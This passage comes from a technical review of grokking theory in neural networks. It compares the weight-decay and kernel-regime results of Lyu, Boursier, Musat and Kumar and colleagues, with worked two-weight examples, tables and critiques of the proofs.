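Lyu and colleagues describe the transition as "very sharp". The early-phase theorems hold at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ and the late-phase theorems at some time before (1 + c)(log α)/λ, where c can be arbitrarily small. With λ = 0.0001, α = 10 and c = 0.1, the window runs from about 20,700 to about 25,300. The transition is sharp relative to the time already spent training, since the window's 4,600 time units are a fifth of the time elapsed by its centre, but they amount to 2.3 million steps at a learning rate of 0.002.

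Lyu and colleagues explain on their poster why the switch is relatively short. Once the norm has fallen to order (log(1/λ))^(1/L), the weights reach a KKT point within a further o((1/λ) log(1/λ)) time. Because λ is a power of α, log(1/λ) is proportional to log α, so this remaining time is a vanishing fraction of the (log α)/λ that the norm takes to decay.

The two-weight model shows how large α must be for this to happen. After the model fits its example, its weights satisfy uv = α²e^(−2λt) and, very nearly, u² − v² = 1. The ratio v/u is 1 in the initial direction and 0 at the minimum-norm solution (1, 0). The table gives this ratio at the beginning, centre and end of the window for c = 0.1.

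| α | v/u at 0.9 (log α)/λ | v/u at (log α)/λ | v/u at 1.1 (log α)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.995 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

With α = 10, the model has already left the initial direction when the window opens and is still far from the minimum-norm solution when it closes. Nearly the whole transition falls within the window only when α is enormous. In every row, v/u takes 2.3/λ to fall from 0.95 to 0.10, which is 23,000 time units for λ = 0.0001. Larger initial weights delay the transition but do not speed it up.

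The interval from 20,700 to 25,300 therefore illustrates the formula and is not a forecast for a network with α = 10. Even the definition of α matters at this size. The initial weights are αw̄, so doubling the length of w̄ and halving α would leave the training run unchanged, but the formula would give a time earlier by (log 2)/λ, or 6,900 time units, which is longer than the interval. This ambiguity disappears in the limit of large α, since log α eventually exceeds any constant. The modular-addition run of Lyu and colleagues described at the start of the report used a standard initialisation without extra scaling. If that counts as α = 1, the formula gives a delay of zero, yet test accuracy jumped only after roughly 20,000 time units, or 2/λ.

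With weight decay, the transition is sharper than in some other accounts of grokking. Lyu and colleagues compare it with training on randomly perturbed labels, where the noise slowly moves the weights towards a solution that generalises. In that setting, the network still has its early solution after a number of steps of order η^(−a), for any a between 1 and 2, and moves to better solutions at times of order η^(−2). The ratio of these two times tends to infinity as the learning rate η goes to zero, so the change looks abrupt only on a logarithmic time axis. With weight decay, the ratio is (1 + c)/(1 − c), which can be arbitrarily close to 1. In classification without weight decay, the transition is far more gradual.

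### The guarantee covers some moments, not all later ones

Lyu and colleagues state in their poster that the model satisfies the KKT conditions at time (1 + c)(log α)/λ, but their paper's theorems prove only that it does so at some time in the window. The averaging argument allows the gradient to be small at one moment and larger afterwards, so the weights may come close to a KKT point and then move away from it.

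Adding a second input to the two-weight model gives an example. Let

f = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

with the single training example x = (1, 2) and target 1. The weights with u₁ = 1 and all others zero fit the example and satisfy the KKT condition, with norm 1. But the second input is twice as large, so using it is cheaper. Setting u₂ = 0.71 and the rest to zero also fits the example, with a norm of only 0.71. The first solution is not even a local optimum, because shifting a little weight from u₁ to u₂ already reduces the norm.

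If training starts with u₂ = v₂ = 0, it can never leave the worse solution, because the gradient with respect to u₂ is proportional to u₂. If u₂ is slightly positive near the worse solution, it grows at rate λ. For λ = 0.0001, it takes about 69,000 time units to grow a thousandfold, three times the 23,000 that the formula gives for α = 10. During this time the weights nearly satisfy the KKT condition, and then they move away from that point. Lyu and colleagues initialise such models with all weights equal, which does not set u₂ to zero, but their general theorems do not rule out this kind of detour.

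Boursier and colleagues remove this limitation for many regression problems. Besides the slow drift described at the start of the report, they prove that as λ goes to zero, every limit point of the final weights is a KKT point of the problem of minimising the norm over the set of solutions that training reaches. If the path along this set leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, the final weights converge to that minimum. The proof requires neither a homogeneous network nor large initial weights.

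The theorem of Boursier and colleagues requires the loss to be three times continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU, and the solutions to form a smooth surface without saddle points. The weights must also stay bounded when the network is trained without weight decay. This excludes classification problems in which the network can separate the classes, a case that Boursier and colleagues leave open. The theorem also does not reproduce the sharp switch, because the drift towards low norm takes a time of order 1/λ. The switch is sharp only if α grows as well, which makes the wait before the switch much longer than 1/λ.

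### KKT points that are not optima

Whether a KKT point is an optimum depends on the architecture. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) examined the KKT points that gradient flow reaches in classification without weight decay. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, the KKT point reached is always a global optimum, but in fully connected two-layer ReLU networks it may not be even a local optimum. They construct a dataset on which gradient flow in these ReLU networks, starting from random weights, has a positive probability of ending at a KKT point that is not a local optimum.

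In an example from Vardi and colleagues, one hidden unit keeps growing while another stops changing. The second unit's weights tend to zero relative to the total norm, so the limiting direction does not use that unit. For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, including diagonal ones, they show that the KKT point is a global optimum if every hidden unit has non-zero weights there. For ReLU networks, they need the stronger condition that every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example, and they can then guarantee only a local optimum. Neither guarantee holds for networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks.

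These results show that the KKT conditions are too weak to identify the maximum-margin solution, but not how often training with large initial weights and weight decay stops at a poor KKT point. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) gives examples of training with weight decay in which a network with small initial weights approaches a solution that fits the data but does not minimise the regularised loss, however many units the network has. Lyu and colleagues study large initial weights, so these examples do not contradict the two-phase account. The solution in these examples is also sparse, so a network that does not reach the smallest norm does not necessarily generalise badly.

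In one case, matrix completion, Lyu and colleagues prove convergence to a global optimum themselves. The task is to predict the missing entries of a symmetric matrix X* from the observed ones. The model is W = UUᵀ − VVᵀ, a matrix version of u² − v². Their Theorem 3.12 assumes that X* has a low, bounded rank, that its content is not concentrated in a few rows, and that the number of observed entries is at least of order d log² d for a d × d matrix. It also adds a small random perturbation to the initial weights to keep training from getting stuck at a saddle point. Gradient flow then converges to a global minimum of the regularised loss, and with high probability the error in the recovered matrix is at most of order √λ · log d for a fixed family of such matrices. The theorem holds for a fixed α but does not bound the time this takes, so it does not show that recovery happens near time (log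 α)/λ.

### From a new predictor to better test accuracy

Theorems 3.5 and 3.10 describe which solution the weights approach, but neither involves test data. A switch of solutions may leave test accuracy unchanged, as in the two-weight model with one input, or make it worse, as in a task that Lyu and colleagues construct. A proof of grokking has to show that the early predictor does badly on test data and the late one does well.

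*To Grok Grokking* makes this objection explicitly, stating that convergence to a KKT point does not establish global optimality and that the result "does not provably imply grokking". The objection is right about the general theorems, but Lyu and colleagues come close to proving the whole sequence for matrix completion. They show that if U and V both start at the same multiple of the identity matrix, then at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ the model reproduces the observed entries and predicts 0 for every unobserved entry that the matrix's symmetry does not determine. This remains true if the random perturbation is small enough. The early test error is therefore large whenever the missing entries are large, and Theorem 3.12 shows that the error eventually becomes small. They do not give an upper bound on how long the recovery takes.

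For ridge regression, *To Grok Grokking* proves the whole sequence at finite values of the training settings. It measures the delay from the last step at which the training error is above a small threshold to the first step at which the test error falls below a chosen level. With random initial weights and enough training examples and features, a sufficiently small λ makes this delay arbitrarily long with high probability. The regularised loss is convex, so its KKT points are global optima and the difficulties of the previous section do not arise. But the features are fixed, so the proof covers a delay that involves no switch from the kernel regime to feature learning.

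*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) studies gradient descent in discrete steps and needs only approximate homogeneity. It shows that if training spends long enough near global minimisers with a small gradient, a layer-by-layer measure of variation in the predictions decreases. A smaller value supports better generalisation. However, the result assumes that training comes near a global minimiser, which Theorems 3.5 and 3.10 do not prove.

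*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) predicts when test accuracy reaches a chosen target. It analyses a model with a "core" part, which carries the signal, and "nuisance" weights. The paper maps the conditions under which the model generalises early, groks or never reaches the target. In its simulations, the predicted time agreed with the observed one whenever the model reached the target. If weight decay was too strong for the signal, the model never reached the target. Theorems 3.5 and 3.10 cannot describe this failure because they let λ go to zero.

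## The late phase as slow movement along the zero-loss set

Boursier and colleagues describe how the weights move from the kernel solution to the low-norm solution, which the theorems of Lyu and colleagues do not track. In the limit of small weight decay, the weights drift slowly along the zero-loss set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

### Steepest descent on a surface

Suppose the weights w lie on the zero-loss set, and that this set is a smooth surface near w. A direction v is tangent to the surface if a small step along it leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order:

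∇f(w; xᵢ) · v = 0 for every i.

These directions make up the tangent space at w. The projection Π_w keeps the part of a vector that lies in the tangent space and removes the part perpendicular to it. In the two-weight addition model, for example, the weights reach (0, 2) on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. This vector is the sum of (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the line, and (−1, 1), which runs along it, so Π_w(w) = (−1, 1).

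The gradient of ½‖w‖² is w itself, so without constraints the norm falls fastest in the direction −w. The steepest direction that stays on the surface is −Π_w(w). Riemannian gradient flow, named after the geometry of curved surfaces, follows this direction continuously:

dw/dτ = −Π_w(w), where τ = λt.

This path is a straight line in the addition model, but on a curved surface it bends because the tangent space turns as the weights move.

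Along the flow, ½‖w‖² falls at the rate ‖Π_w(w)‖². The weights stop when the projection Π_w(w) is zero, that is, when w is perpendicular to the surface. If the gradients ∇f(w; xᵢ) are linearly independent, w is then a linear combination of them, as the KKT condition for the minimum-norm problem requires. In the limit of small λ, the strength of weight decay enters only through the rescaled time τ, so it changes how fast the weights move along the surface but not their path.

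### What the loss must look like

Boursier and colleagues assume the smoothness and boundedness conditions from the previous section, along with a technical condition on the training loss F that rules out endless oscillation. Polynomials, exponentials and logarithms all meet this technical condition. Together, these conditions ensure that gradient flow without weight decay converges to a single point.

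The smooth surface that the theorem requires is the set of stationary points of F (where ∇F = 0) connected to this limit. The Hessian ∇²F, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, must also have the same rank at every point of the surface, and its non-zero eigenvalues must stay above some positive constant, so that the loss curves upwards away from the surface by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Weight decay pushes the weights off the surface with a strength of order λ, while the loss gradient brings them back at a rate proportional to their distance from it. The two effects balance at a distance of order λ.

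The model f = (u² − v²)x meets all these conditions. With the single training example x = 1 and target 1, its solutions with positive u form the curve u² − v² = 1. On this curve, the Hessian of the loss (f − 1)² has one non-zero eigenvalue, 8(u² + v²), which is at least 8. The assumptions do not require the training loss to be zero on the surface, so the theorem also applies when training ends in a valley of local minima that fit the data imperfectly.

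### A fast phase and a slow phase

Proposition 1 of Boursier and colleagues covers the fast phase. Let w_λ(t) be the weights under gradient flow with weight decay, and w_GF(t) the weights without it, from the same starting point. As λ goes to zero, the two paths converge to each other on any fixed time interval, because

‖w_λ(t) − w_GF(t)‖ ≤ λt · e^(ct) · R.

In this bound, R is the largest weight norm in a region around the path, and c limits how quickly the gradient of F changes there. The bound grows exponentially with time, but at time log(1/λ)/(2c) it is still of order √λ · log(1/λ), which tends to zero as λ does. This time tends to infinity, so by then the flow without weight decay has converged and the fast phase is over. With λ = 0.001 and c = 1, this time is about 3.5, whereas 1/λ is 1,000.

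Boursier and colleagues' proof of Proposition 2 implies that joining the phases does not require this order of magnitude, although they describe it as necessary. The weights stay near the end point of the fast phase until t becomes comparable with 1/λ, so any later time that is still much smaller than 1/λ would work equally well.

For the slow phase, they rewrite the training equation in rescaled time:

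dw/dτ = −w − (1/λ)∇F(w).

The last term becomes enormous as λ shrinks, unless the weights are very close to the surface where ∇F is zero. To deal with it, the proof uses a map Φ that sends each point near the surface to the point where gradient flow without weight decay would take it. Moving a point along that flow does not change its destination. The enormous term therefore has no effect on Φ(w), which obeys

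dΦ(w)/dτ = −DΦ_w(w),

where DΦ_w is the derivative of Φ at w. The factor 1/λ has disappeared. On the surface itself, Φ leaves every point in place and its derivative equals the projection Π_w, so this equation becomes the Riemannian flow. The steep valley walls keep w close to Φ(w), which completes the argument. Earlier research on the drift that noisy gradients cause had established the properties of Φ that this proof uses.

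By Proposition 2, as λ goes to zero, the weights at rescaled time τ converge to the Riemannian flow that starts where the fast phase ends. The convergence is uniform on any interval from ε > 0 to T. It cannot extend to τ = 0, because the whole fast phase shrinks to that instant. In the limit, the path jumps from the initial weights to the surface and then moves continuously.

### Where the movement ends

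Proposition 2 covers only a finite stretch of rescaled time, so it does not rule out that the weights later leave the path. Proposition 3 concerns the final weights directly. At the end of training, the regularised loss has zero gradient, so λw = −∇F(w). The final weights lie within a distance of order λ of the surface, where ∇F is approximately the Hessian multiplied by the displacement from the surface. This product is perpendicular to the surface, so w is too, up to an error that vanishes as λ goes to zero. Boursier and colleagues use this argument to obtain the KKT property of the final weights.

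The surface may contain several KKT points. Proposition 4 identifies the one the weights stay near if the Riemannian flow converges to a strict local minimum w*, a point with a smaller norm than every other nearby point on the surface. On any small enough sphere around w*, the regularised loss exceeds its value at w* by at least a fixed multiple of λ. Gradient flow never increases the regularised loss, so once the weights are inside the sphere and their loss is below that level, they cannot leave.

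Under these conditions, the order in which λ goes to zero and t goes to infinity decides the result:

lim(t → ∞) lim(λ → 0) w_λ(t) = lim(t → ∞) w_GF(t)

lim(λ → 0) lim(t → ∞) w_λ(t) = w*

Boursier and colleagues characterise grokking by a difference between these limits. But the limits can differ without delayed generalisation, because different weights can give the same predictions, as they do in the model f = (u² − v²)x.

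### The kernel regime as part of the slow movement

The same model shows how this account fits with that of Lyu and colleagues, which Boursier and colleagues criticise for leaving out the slow movement along the solution set. In the run tabulated earlier, with λ = 0.001 and initial weights (100, 100), the fast phase is over by time 0.0001. All later training is movement along the curve u² − v² = 1. Projecting w onto the tangent of this curve gives

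du/dτ = −2uv²/(u² + v²)
dv/dτ = −2u²v/(u² + v²)

These equations imply that uv falls as e^(−2τ), which agrees with the exact solution found earlier. Yet the weights keep nearly their initial direction for much of the time up to (log α)/λ. Most of what Lyu and colleagues call the early phase therefore happens during what Boursier and colleagues call the slow phase.

Far from the origin, the curve is almost a straight line pointing at the origin. The weight vector is nearly tangent to the curve there, so the weights shrink almost without changing direction. Their direction changes near (1, 0), where the curve bends.

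The geometry also explains why Lyu and colleagues find a time of (log α)/λ and Boursier and colleagues find a time of order 1/λ. The projection of w is never longer than w, so the norm cannot fall faster than e^(−λt) on the zero-loss set. If the slow path starts at a norm of order α, the weights need a time of at least about (log α)/λ to reach a norm of order 1. For a fixed α, this time is a constant multiple of 1/λ.

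The theorem of Boursier and colleagues is more general because it takes the end point of the fast phase as given, whether or not that point is the kernel solution. For the same reason, it does not describe the early predictor. It also excludes separable classification, which the theorems of Lyu and colleagues cover, because the fast phase then has no end point from which the slow path could start.

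### Three simulated examples

Boursier and colleagues ran gradient descent with small weight decay on three synthetic regression problems. The table gives approximate gradient flow times, calculated as the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Model | Training data | λ | Early solution reached | Late solution reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrix factors | 200 of the 400 entries of a rank-3 matrix | 0.001 | 1 | 10,000 |
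| ReLU network with 100 hidden units | 10 points | 0.001 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Diagonal linear network | 12 points | 0.0001 | 100 | 100,000 |

The first problem was to recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. The model was a product UVᵀ of two 20 × 10 matrices, whose initial entries were drawn from a standard normal distribution. Such a product can have up to ten non-zero singular values, which measure the strength of a matrix's independent components, while the true matrix had three. By time 1, the model's singular values had settled at large positive values. From around time 100, three of them approached the true values and the rest began to decay towards zero. By time 10,000, the model had recovered the whole matrix, including the unobserved half.

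Norm reduction produces this result because the sum of the singular values of a matrix M, its nuclear norm, satisfies

‖M‖_* = minimum of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all factors with UVᵀ = M.

Among products that match the observed entries, the one with the smallest sum of singular values therefore has the smallest weight norm. Minimising this sum tends to set many singular values to zero, which favours low rank.

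The ReLU network had one input and was trained on ten points, drawn between −2 and 2, from a function made of three ReLU units. Its initial weights had a fairly large variance of 4. The early solution fitted the points but generalised poorly. The late solution had a much smaller norm and came much closer to the true function. Boursier and colleagues attribute this improvement to the small number of kinks that low-norm solutions are believed to have.

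In the diagonal network, each of the 61 coefficients was a product of two weights. The inputs were a constant and the cosines and sines of a single variable, and the true function used only three of them. Minimising the weight norm here minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which favours sparse solutions. The test error fell to zero in the late phase. Boursier and colleagues point out that training could reach the same solution without weight decay if it started from much smaller weights, but that this would take longer.

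The late solutions appear at time 10/λ in the first and third problems and at 100/λ in the second. The theorem predicts how this time scales with λ but not the constant factor, which evidently can be large.

### Singular points

None of the three examples fully meets the assumptions. ReLU is not smooth, and the other two problems involve singular points, where the gradients of the training outputs are linearly dependent. The zero-loss set can cross itself at such a point, where it then has no single tangent space. Boursier and colleagues prove that the stationary points of a diagonal network form a smooth surface where no weight is zero. They prove the same for matrix problems with square, invertible factors, which are wider than those in their simulation.

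However, the low-norm solutions of these problems are sparse or have low rank, so the slow movement leads towards the points that the proofs exclude. In the matrix example, for instance, if both factors have rank 3, small changes to them can change the product UVᵀ only within a 111-dimensional space, so the gradients of the 200 observed entries cannot all be independent. Proposition 2 still describes the movement while the weights remain near regular points of the surface, but Boursier and colleagues leave convergence to a singular end point as an open problem.

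Musat proves a theorem that seems to remove this difficulty. For a smooth enough network and any fixed inputs, almost every choice of target outputs gives a zero-loss set without singular points. This follows from the Morse–Sard theorem, according to which the set of outputs that a smooth function takes at its singular points has zero volume.

But targets that follow a simple rule are not chosen at random. The possible values of 200 observed entries in a 20 × 20 matrix form a 200-dimensional space, and the values that come from rank-3 matrices form a subset of dimension at most 111. This subset has zero volume, so Musat's theorem does not apply to it. Adding random noise to the entries would restore the guarantee, but the data would no longer come from a rank-3 matrix. The theorem therefore does not cover a problem in which the late solution generalises perfectly.

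### Why the loss does not push the weights along the surface

In work concurrent with that of Boursier and colleagues, Musat also described the late phase as norm minimisation on the zero-loss set, for squared loss with the penalty λ‖w‖². His first theorem assumes that training starts on this set, so the regularised loss is initially λ‖w(0)‖². Gradient flow never increases the regularised loss, so the training loss never exceeds this value. The weights therefore stay as close to the set as desired if λ is small enough. Unlike the result of Boursier and colleagues, the theorem does not cover the approach to the set.

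His main theorem states that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set close to it. Within a bounded region free of singular points, there is a constant C such that

|cos(angle between v and ∇F(w))| < C · (distance from w to the zero-loss set)

for every tangent direction v at the point of the set nearest to w. Musat illustrates this with the loss (y − x²)², which is zero on a parabola. Moving away from the point (0.5, 0.25) along the perpendicular, on the upper side of the curve, the angle between the gradient and the tangent is about 85.6 degrees at a distance of 0.1 and 89.6 degrees at a distance of 0.01. He concludes that the loss keeps the weights near the set, while weight decay alone moves them along it.

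The conclusion is right, but the two theorems do not quite prove it. When the training loss is of order λ, the weights can be at a distance of order √λ from the zero-loss set. The loss gradient there is also of order √λ, and multiplying it by the bound on the cosine leaves a component along the surface of order λ, which is as large as the effect of weight decay. The argument works only if the distance is of order λ, where weight decay and the loss gradient balance. The component of the loss gradient along the surface is then at most of order λ², which is negligible. In the addition model, for instance, the weights settle at about 0.7λ from the line of solutions. The proof by Boursier and colleagues avoids the problem by using the map Φ.

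Musat also tested the predicted direction on five two-layer ReLU networks with 128 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 11. This task has 66 unordered pairs of numbers (his appendix gives 77), and he kept seven for testing. He trained the networks by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 and λ = 0.0001. To find the norm-minimising direction at a given moment, he ran 100 steps without weight decay to reach a nearby point with almost no loss, then projected −w onto the tangent space. He compared this direction with the actual change in the weights, measured over ten steps to average out rapid oscillations.

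The measure was cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was highest while the test loss was falling, as the account predicts for that period. In the limit the theory describes, however, the similarity would be close to 1 from the moment the network has fitted its data. The lower values outside the grokking period show that the limit describes these networks less accurately at those times.

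### The first layer on its own

Movement along the zero-loss set involves all the weights at once, which makes it hard to see how the features change. Musat isolates the first layer of a two-layer network by assuming that the second layer is always the best one for the current first layer. Let X contain the training inputs and Y the targets, with one row per example, and let H = σ(XW₁) be the outputs of the hidden units, where σ is the activation function. If there are more hidden units than examples, the smallest second-layer weights that fit the data are usually

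W₂ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y.

Their squared norm is Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Minimising the total weight norm then means minimising a function of the first layer alone:

‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)

The second term is small if the hidden units make the targets easy to fit with small weights. Reducing the norm therefore gives the first layer a reason to change its features, even though the training loss is already zero. With A = (HHᵀ)⁻¹, the gradient flow is

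dW₁/dτ = Xᵀ((AYYᵀAH) ⊙ σ′(XW₁)) − W₁,

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry and τ is measured so that weight decay alone would shrink the weights as e^(−τ). The first term improves the features and the second shrinks the weights.

Musat simulated this equation for addition modulo 37, with ReLU units and 70 per cent of the 703 unordered pairs as training data. That is about 492 examples, just below the 512 hidden units. The first layer started at random, and the second layer was always the exact minimum-norm fit, so the training loss was zero throughout. In five runs, the test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100 per cent after about 2,000. At a step size of 0.001, these step counts correspond to τ = 0.5 and τ = 2.

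The simulation has no fitting phase. It begins with a regression on random features, much like a kernel predictor, and generalises purely by moving from one solution that fits the data to another. The first-layer weights also develop the structure that other researchers have found in networks trained on modular addition. Each number has a vector of first-layer weights, and by the end these vectors lie on circles, with different hidden units used for circles of different frequencies.

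The timing is less reliable, because the second layer of a real network does not adapt instantly. It can fit the data quickly, but any part of its weights that does not affect the training outputs shrinks only through weight decay, as slowly as the first layer. For example, in a linear network with one hidden unit, fitting the data requires w₁w₂ = 1, and Musat's equation becomes dw₁/dτ = 1/w₁³ − w₁. Riemannian flow on both weights multiplies this expression by w₁²/(w₁² + w₂²). At w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the true movement is 17 times slower than the approximation. The simulation therefore supports norm reduction as a mechanism for delayed generalisation, but its step counts do not predict how long a trained network would take.

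### Other optimisers and forms of weight decay

The path of steepest norm reduction follows from plain gradient flow with ordinary weight decay. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) takes this picture as its starting point and seeks to cover the optimisers that practitioners use, including AdamW and Muon. It requires only that each update satisfy

‖W(t+1)‖² ≤ (1 − λ)‖W(t)‖² + ρ_t,

where ρ_t is a bounded contribution from the task. The paper proves that several common optimisers meet this condition if their gradients are bounded. But the condition limits only the size of the weights. Many paths along the zero-loss set satisfy it, so it does not extend the theorem about the direction of steepest norm reduction to those optimisers.

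A different form of weight decay can lead to a different solution. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) studies a rule that applies decay selectively to individual weights. Under this rule, the weights also move along the set of stationary points, but towards points from which no other nearby stationary point is at least as small in every coordinate. In the two-weight addition model, all solutions with two non-negative weights have this property, because reducing one weight means increasing the other. The rule would therefore leave the weights near (0, 2), where the test error is 2, and the model would not generalise.

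### The missing link to test error

In the simulations of Boursier and colleagues, the test error falls with the norm, but their theorems do not guarantee this, and others have found exceptions. Zhang (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reports an optimiser that finds high-norm solutions that generalise, and Junior (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found models that generalised while their norm grew.

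*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* attempts to bound the test error. It divides the possible inputs into cells, one around each training example. The test error is at most three times the sum of three quantities: the difference between the true function and the training label within each cell, the error on the training examples, and the variation in the network's predictions within each cell. The first does not depend on training and the second is small once the network fits its data, so only the third is left to account for late improvement.

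The paper shows that weight decay multiplies part of a bound on this variation by (1 − 2ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate. That part therefore shrinks over a time of order 1/λ, the same timescale as the movement along the zero-loss set. Other terms in the bound do not shrink this way, including one proportional to ‖∇F‖/λ. During the slow movement, the loss gradient balances the part of weight decay perpendicular to the surface, so ‖∇F‖ is roughly λ times the perpendicular part of w. The term in ‖∇F‖/λ therefore does not become negligible when λ is small. Whether the bound improves at all depends on constants that the theorem does not evaluate.

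The paper's result on delayed generalisation also assumes that part of the zero-loss set separates the initial weights from a small ball around the origin, so that the weights have to come close to that part of the set as they shrink. A smooth surface can separate two regions only if its dimension is one less than the number of weights. By the dimension count at the start of the report, the zero-loss set usually loses one dimension for each number the network has to fit, so the assumption usually fails when the network has to fit two or more numbers.

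## Which phase learns the features

During training, a network can fit its data, change its features and reduce its weight norm. These events can happen in different orders, and each can be measured separately.

The training loss measures the fit. Training accuracy is a coarser sign, because it can reach 100 per cent while the loss is still well above zero. The weight norm follows directly from the weights. For the features, the tangent kernel K offers two signs. The scale-free distance between the kernels at two times, defined earlier, shows whether the features have changed at all. The alignment of the kernel with the labels shows whether the features suit the task:

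alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ · ‖y‖²)

Here y is the vector of labels, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The alignment is 1 when K is a multiple of yyᵀ. It is low when the labels lie mostly along directions in which K has small eigenvalues. Neither sign changes when the kernel is only scaled down.

All three events occur in a four-weight version of the earlier diagonal model:

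f = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

Suppose the input (1, 0) has target 1 and the input (0, 1) has target 0. All four weights start at α = 100, λ is 0.001, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Time | Training error, \|f − y\|, at (1, 0) | Weight norm | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 200 | 0.71 |
| 2,303 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 0.71 |
| 3,454 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 | 0.71 |
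| 4,605 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 5,756 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| 6,908 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The model fits its data almost at once. The norm then falls by 97 per cent before the alignment visibly changes, and the features adapt only around time (log α)/λ = 4,605. In the regime that Lyu and colleagues study, fitting therefore comes first, then the fall in norm, then feature learning. Once fitted, this model predicts almost exactly x₁ for every input, so a better-aligned kernel does not always improve predictions.

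### Late feature learning without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that grokking occurs when a network starts in the kernel regime and learns features only later. Their main experiment uses plain gradient descent without weight decay. The target depends on a single direction β in a D-dimensional input:

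y(x) = ½(β · x)²

The inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1/D in each coordinate. The model is a two-layer network with N hidden units and fixed output weights:

f(w; x) = (A/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The output scale A (α in the paper) controls how lazy the network is. Kumar and colleagues subtract the network's initial output and divide the learning rate by A². Early in training, each step then changes the outputs by an amount independent of A but moves the weights by an amount proportional to 1/A. A larger A therefore slows the change in features without slowing the initial fit.

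The parameter ε controls how well the initial features suit the task. For a wide network, the initial kernel is, up to a constant factor,

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)²

Linear functions of the input have eigenvalue 1/D under this kernel, while quadratic functions such as x₁x₂ have only 2ε²/D². (The paper's main text has ε in place of ε², but the derivation in its appendix gives ε².) The kernel predictor therefore strongly favours linear functions, which are useless for this target because it takes the same value at x and −x.

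To follow what the network learns, Kumar and colleagues split its test error into three parts. Let w̄ be the average of the hidden units' weight vectors and M the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. The test error is then

¼((‖β‖² − Aε · Tr M)/D)² + ‖AεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + (A²/D)‖w̄‖²

The term in Tr M measures whether the quadratic part of the output has the right overall size, and the term in ββᵀ measures whether it points in the right direction. The term in w̄ is the error from the linear part. In a run that grokked, the linear part grew first as the network used it to fit the training examples, and the test error rose to a peak. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), M began to align with ββᵀ, the linear part shrank, and the test error fell. The weight norm rose as the network grokked.

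Kumar and colleagues name three conditions for this delay.

1. **The initial kernel is poorly aligned with the labels.** With a large ε, the test loss fell almost as soon as the training loss. A small ε lengthened the delay but gave a lower final test loss. In the kernel regime, the weights must travel a squared distance of about yᵀK⁻¹y to fit the data. This distance is large if K represents the labels poorly, so the kernel approximation breaks down and the network learns new features.
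2. **The training set is of intermediate size.** A kernel predictor needs on the order of D² examples for this target, but a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. With 50 examples the network did not generalise, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.
3. **Training starts in the lazy regime.** At small A, the network learned the useful features immediately and there was no delay. Increasing A lengthened the delay, but also raised the final test loss. In the limit of infinite A, the network never leaves the kernel solution.

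They also varied the alignment without changing A, by using eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels. The network generalised immediately on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, grokked on the 70th and failed to generalise on the 100th. More training data removed the delay on the labels it had grokked, and made some of the harder labels learnable.

Fitting and feature learning are less separate here than in the four-weight model. With squared loss and no weight decay, the weights stop changing once the fit is exact, so any new features must form while some training error remains. Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect. They also trained a two-layer network on modular addition without weight decay. Its training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 2,000, while its training loss was still about 0.06. Test accuracy rose at about epochs 3,000 to 4,000, when the test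 loss fell below that level. The network generalised after it had classified all its training data correctly but before it had finished fitting them.

### MNIST, transformers and student–teacher networks

Kumar and colleagues tested the role of laziness in three settings where other researchers had reported grokking. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, earlier work had induced grokking by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues kept the enlarged weights but reduced A, and the delay disappeared. This supports their view that large initial weights cause a delay by making training lazy. In a two-layer network, different combinations of A and initial weight scale had matching effects when A times the squared weight scale was the same.

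The second setting was a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Lowering the output scale A again removed the delay. At A = 0.5, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and then raising A to 1.4 brought it back. The transformer grokked, but its loss quickly departed from that of its linear approximation. The experiment shows that the output scale controls the delay, but not that the transformer spent the plateau in the kernel regime. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

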